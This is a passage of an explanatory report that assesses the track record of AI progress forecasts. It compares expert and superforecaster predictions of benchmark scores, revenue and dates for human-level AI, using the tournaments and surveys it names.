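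Alexander suggests that people without a worked-out view answer with a length of time that suits how hard a task sounds. If six years sounds right for a fairly hard task, they will say 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. Someone who answers this way can look very accurate in one survey and very inaccurate in the next. Between the two surveys, the median task's expected date became three years later. It would not have changed if people had been predicting a fixed date, and would have become six years later if they had only been repeating a length of time. The 2016 panel's good record may therefore be partly due to the timing of Grace's survey.

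The 2022 panel moved the Putnam date from 2051 to 2027, correcting the earlier panel's worst mistake. The new date was still too late, but by no more than two years.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Benchmarks, the standard sets of problems that developers use to compare AI systems, give forecasters a clear number to predict. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants tried to persuade each other as well as to forecast accurately. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part, of whom 89 were experts and 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Participants made the final changes to their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared.

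By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what then happened in AI:

| Outcome | Experts in the field (%) | Superforecasters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (problems from school mathematics contests) | 21.4 | 9.3 |
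| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 25 | 7.2 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5 | 20.1 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6 | 2.3 |

On the Olympiad question, these probabilities would earn Brier scores of about 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters, where 1 is the worst possible score. All four questions depended on how fast language models improved in general, which was faster than expected, so the four results are more like one large mistake than four separate ones.

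The experts' lead on AI also may not come from knowing more about it. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, which makes their forecasts more accurate when progress is rapid. In climate technology, the experts were again more optimistic about progress than the superforecasters, but less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

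Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which favoured such rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend.

An earlier tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus had produced similar results. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Javier Prieto (2023) analysed 69 questions whose answers were known. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors roughly cancelled out, so an overall measure of the forecasters' optimism would have hidden both.

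Forecasters did much better on benchmarks in a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. Around the end of 2024, 421 people predicted how things would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, published an analysis of the results:

| Benchmark | Best score at the end of 2024 | Median forecast | Score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is an expert's result) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
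| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (everyday tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, and the only large miss was Cybench. Based on the reasons some participants gave, Epoch AI thinks many participants didn't extend the existing trend on Cybench and expected companies to avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous.

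The short wait of one year can't fully explain this success. Prieto found no strong evidence that Metaculus forecasts were worse over about two years than over less than one, and the 2022 panel made some of its worst errors about things only three months away. The AI Digest participants had other advantages. They could see each benchmark's latest score and, for several of them, how fast it had been rising. They had also watched two years of rapid progress since ChatGPT, and they followed AI closely enough to read a specialist newsletter. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were unlikely to assume that progress was about to stop.

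### Revenue and other effects outside the laboratory

The same people were far too low on money. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. (Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.)

The survey organisers gave participants a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI number from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. Many participants seem to have expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure would give $19.2 billion. The outdated figure therefore explains only about $3 billion of the $14 billion shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew almost fivefold in a year.

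Enthusiasts can also overestimate AI's effects outside the laboratory. The median participant expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6 per cent did. Participants gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological and similar weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. Forecasters could extrapolate from years of benchmark scores, but they had much less evidence about public opinion or the risk of weapons.

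One participant, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, had somewhat overestimated progress on benchmarks and greatly underestimated revenue. This reverses the usual complaint that AI does well on tests but disappoints in practice. However, revenue measures what customers will pay, not how much work the systems do for them.

### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* is a detailed story in which AI takes over more and more of AI research and becomes far more capable than people within about three years. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. He agreed that adding detail makes a story less likely to come true, but thought specific hypotheses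 were still worth having.

Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that the measurable quantities had advanced at roughly 65 per cent of the pace in the AI 2027 story. At that rate, something the story places two years after publication would take about three. That rate can't simply be extended to the end of the story, because much of the later progress depends on AI speeding up research, and a small delay to that would delay everything after it.

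The 65 per cent figure combines very different results. The group's estimate of how much AI was already speeding up AI research lowered it. After *AI 2027* came out, the research organisation METR published an experiment in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. The AI Futures Project then decided that it had set its starting point too high, which explained part of the shortfall, and that the speed-up in late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for early 2025. Revenue was ahead of the scenario's prediction, according to a comment by one of the graders on the blog Second Thoughts.

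*AI 2027* can't have a Brier score, because it describes one course of events without attaching a probability to each step. The group chose which quantities to grade and how to combine them. Still, *AI 2027* predicted faster progress overall than occurred, while most of the 2022 forecasts about AI predicted slower progress than occurred.

### Dates for human-level AI

AI Impacts has asked about human-level AI in two ways. High-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means that, for any occupation, people could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. The table shows the year by which respondents collectively gave each an even chance:

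| When respondents answered | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The last row comes from a survey that AI Impacts published in September 2026, as reported by the Hungarian business news site Portfolio in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Over eight years, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years to 18, so the predicted date itself moved earlier. The largest change followed the release of ChatGPT.

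The two columns are inconsistent. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task, people can automate every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but respondents to the latest survey put it 56 years later. The researchers don't know why the gap is so large. People may picture a whole profession, with its responsibilities and human contact, when asked about occupations, and something more like a list of exercises when asked about tasks.

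The form of the question also changes the answer. In 2016, respondents who were asked when there would be a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence gave a median of 40 years, while those who were asked how likely it was within 40 years gave a median of 30 per cent. For a top-forty song, the 50 per cent date was ten years away, but the probability given for ten years was 27.5 per cent. AI Impacts combined both kinds of answer to produce the dates in the table. The effect varied across the ten narrow tasks that Levermore sampled. Asking for a probability gave a later forecast for five, the same forecast for three and an earlier one for two.

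For reasons like these, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range instead of a single year. It combines surveyed experts' answers about tasks and occupations, and calculates a 20 per cent chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. This range is less misleading than "2042" or "2098" alone, although it averages two sets of answers that remain inconsistent.

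The choice of respondents can also affect a survey's results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field. The latest AI Impacts survey may also have the opposite bias, because it probably under-represents researchers at leading AI companies, who may well expect faster progress. It invited people who had published at six academic venues in 2023, and these companies now publish less at such venues. About 10 per cent of those invited replied, leaving 1,580 responses after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. The answers were about 21 months old when they were published.

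### Why good benchmark forecasts don't confirm long-range dates

Forecasters can agree about benchmarks and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive, as Lifland and Ege Erdil, a founder of the AI company Mechanize, do. According to Epoch AI, an important difference between them is how well they think benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI. Erdil can expect scores to rise quickly and still think that most jobs are a long way from automation, because real work is messier than a test. Even RE-Bench, which METR designed to measure research ability, uses tidy problems with quick feedback, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

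So far, forecasters' short-range accuracy hasn't shown whose long-range views to trust. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. In the persuasion tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risks, though those estimates weren't dates for human-level AI.

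Short-range forecasts also provide many results to score, while human-level AI will arrive at most once. Even if it arrives in 2035, a forecaster who gave it an even chance of arriving by 2042 may have been reasonable. The persuasion tournament will provide a more direct test in 2030, when its organisers will ask the philosopher Nick Bostrom whether artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that he would say yes, and the experts gave 9 per cent.
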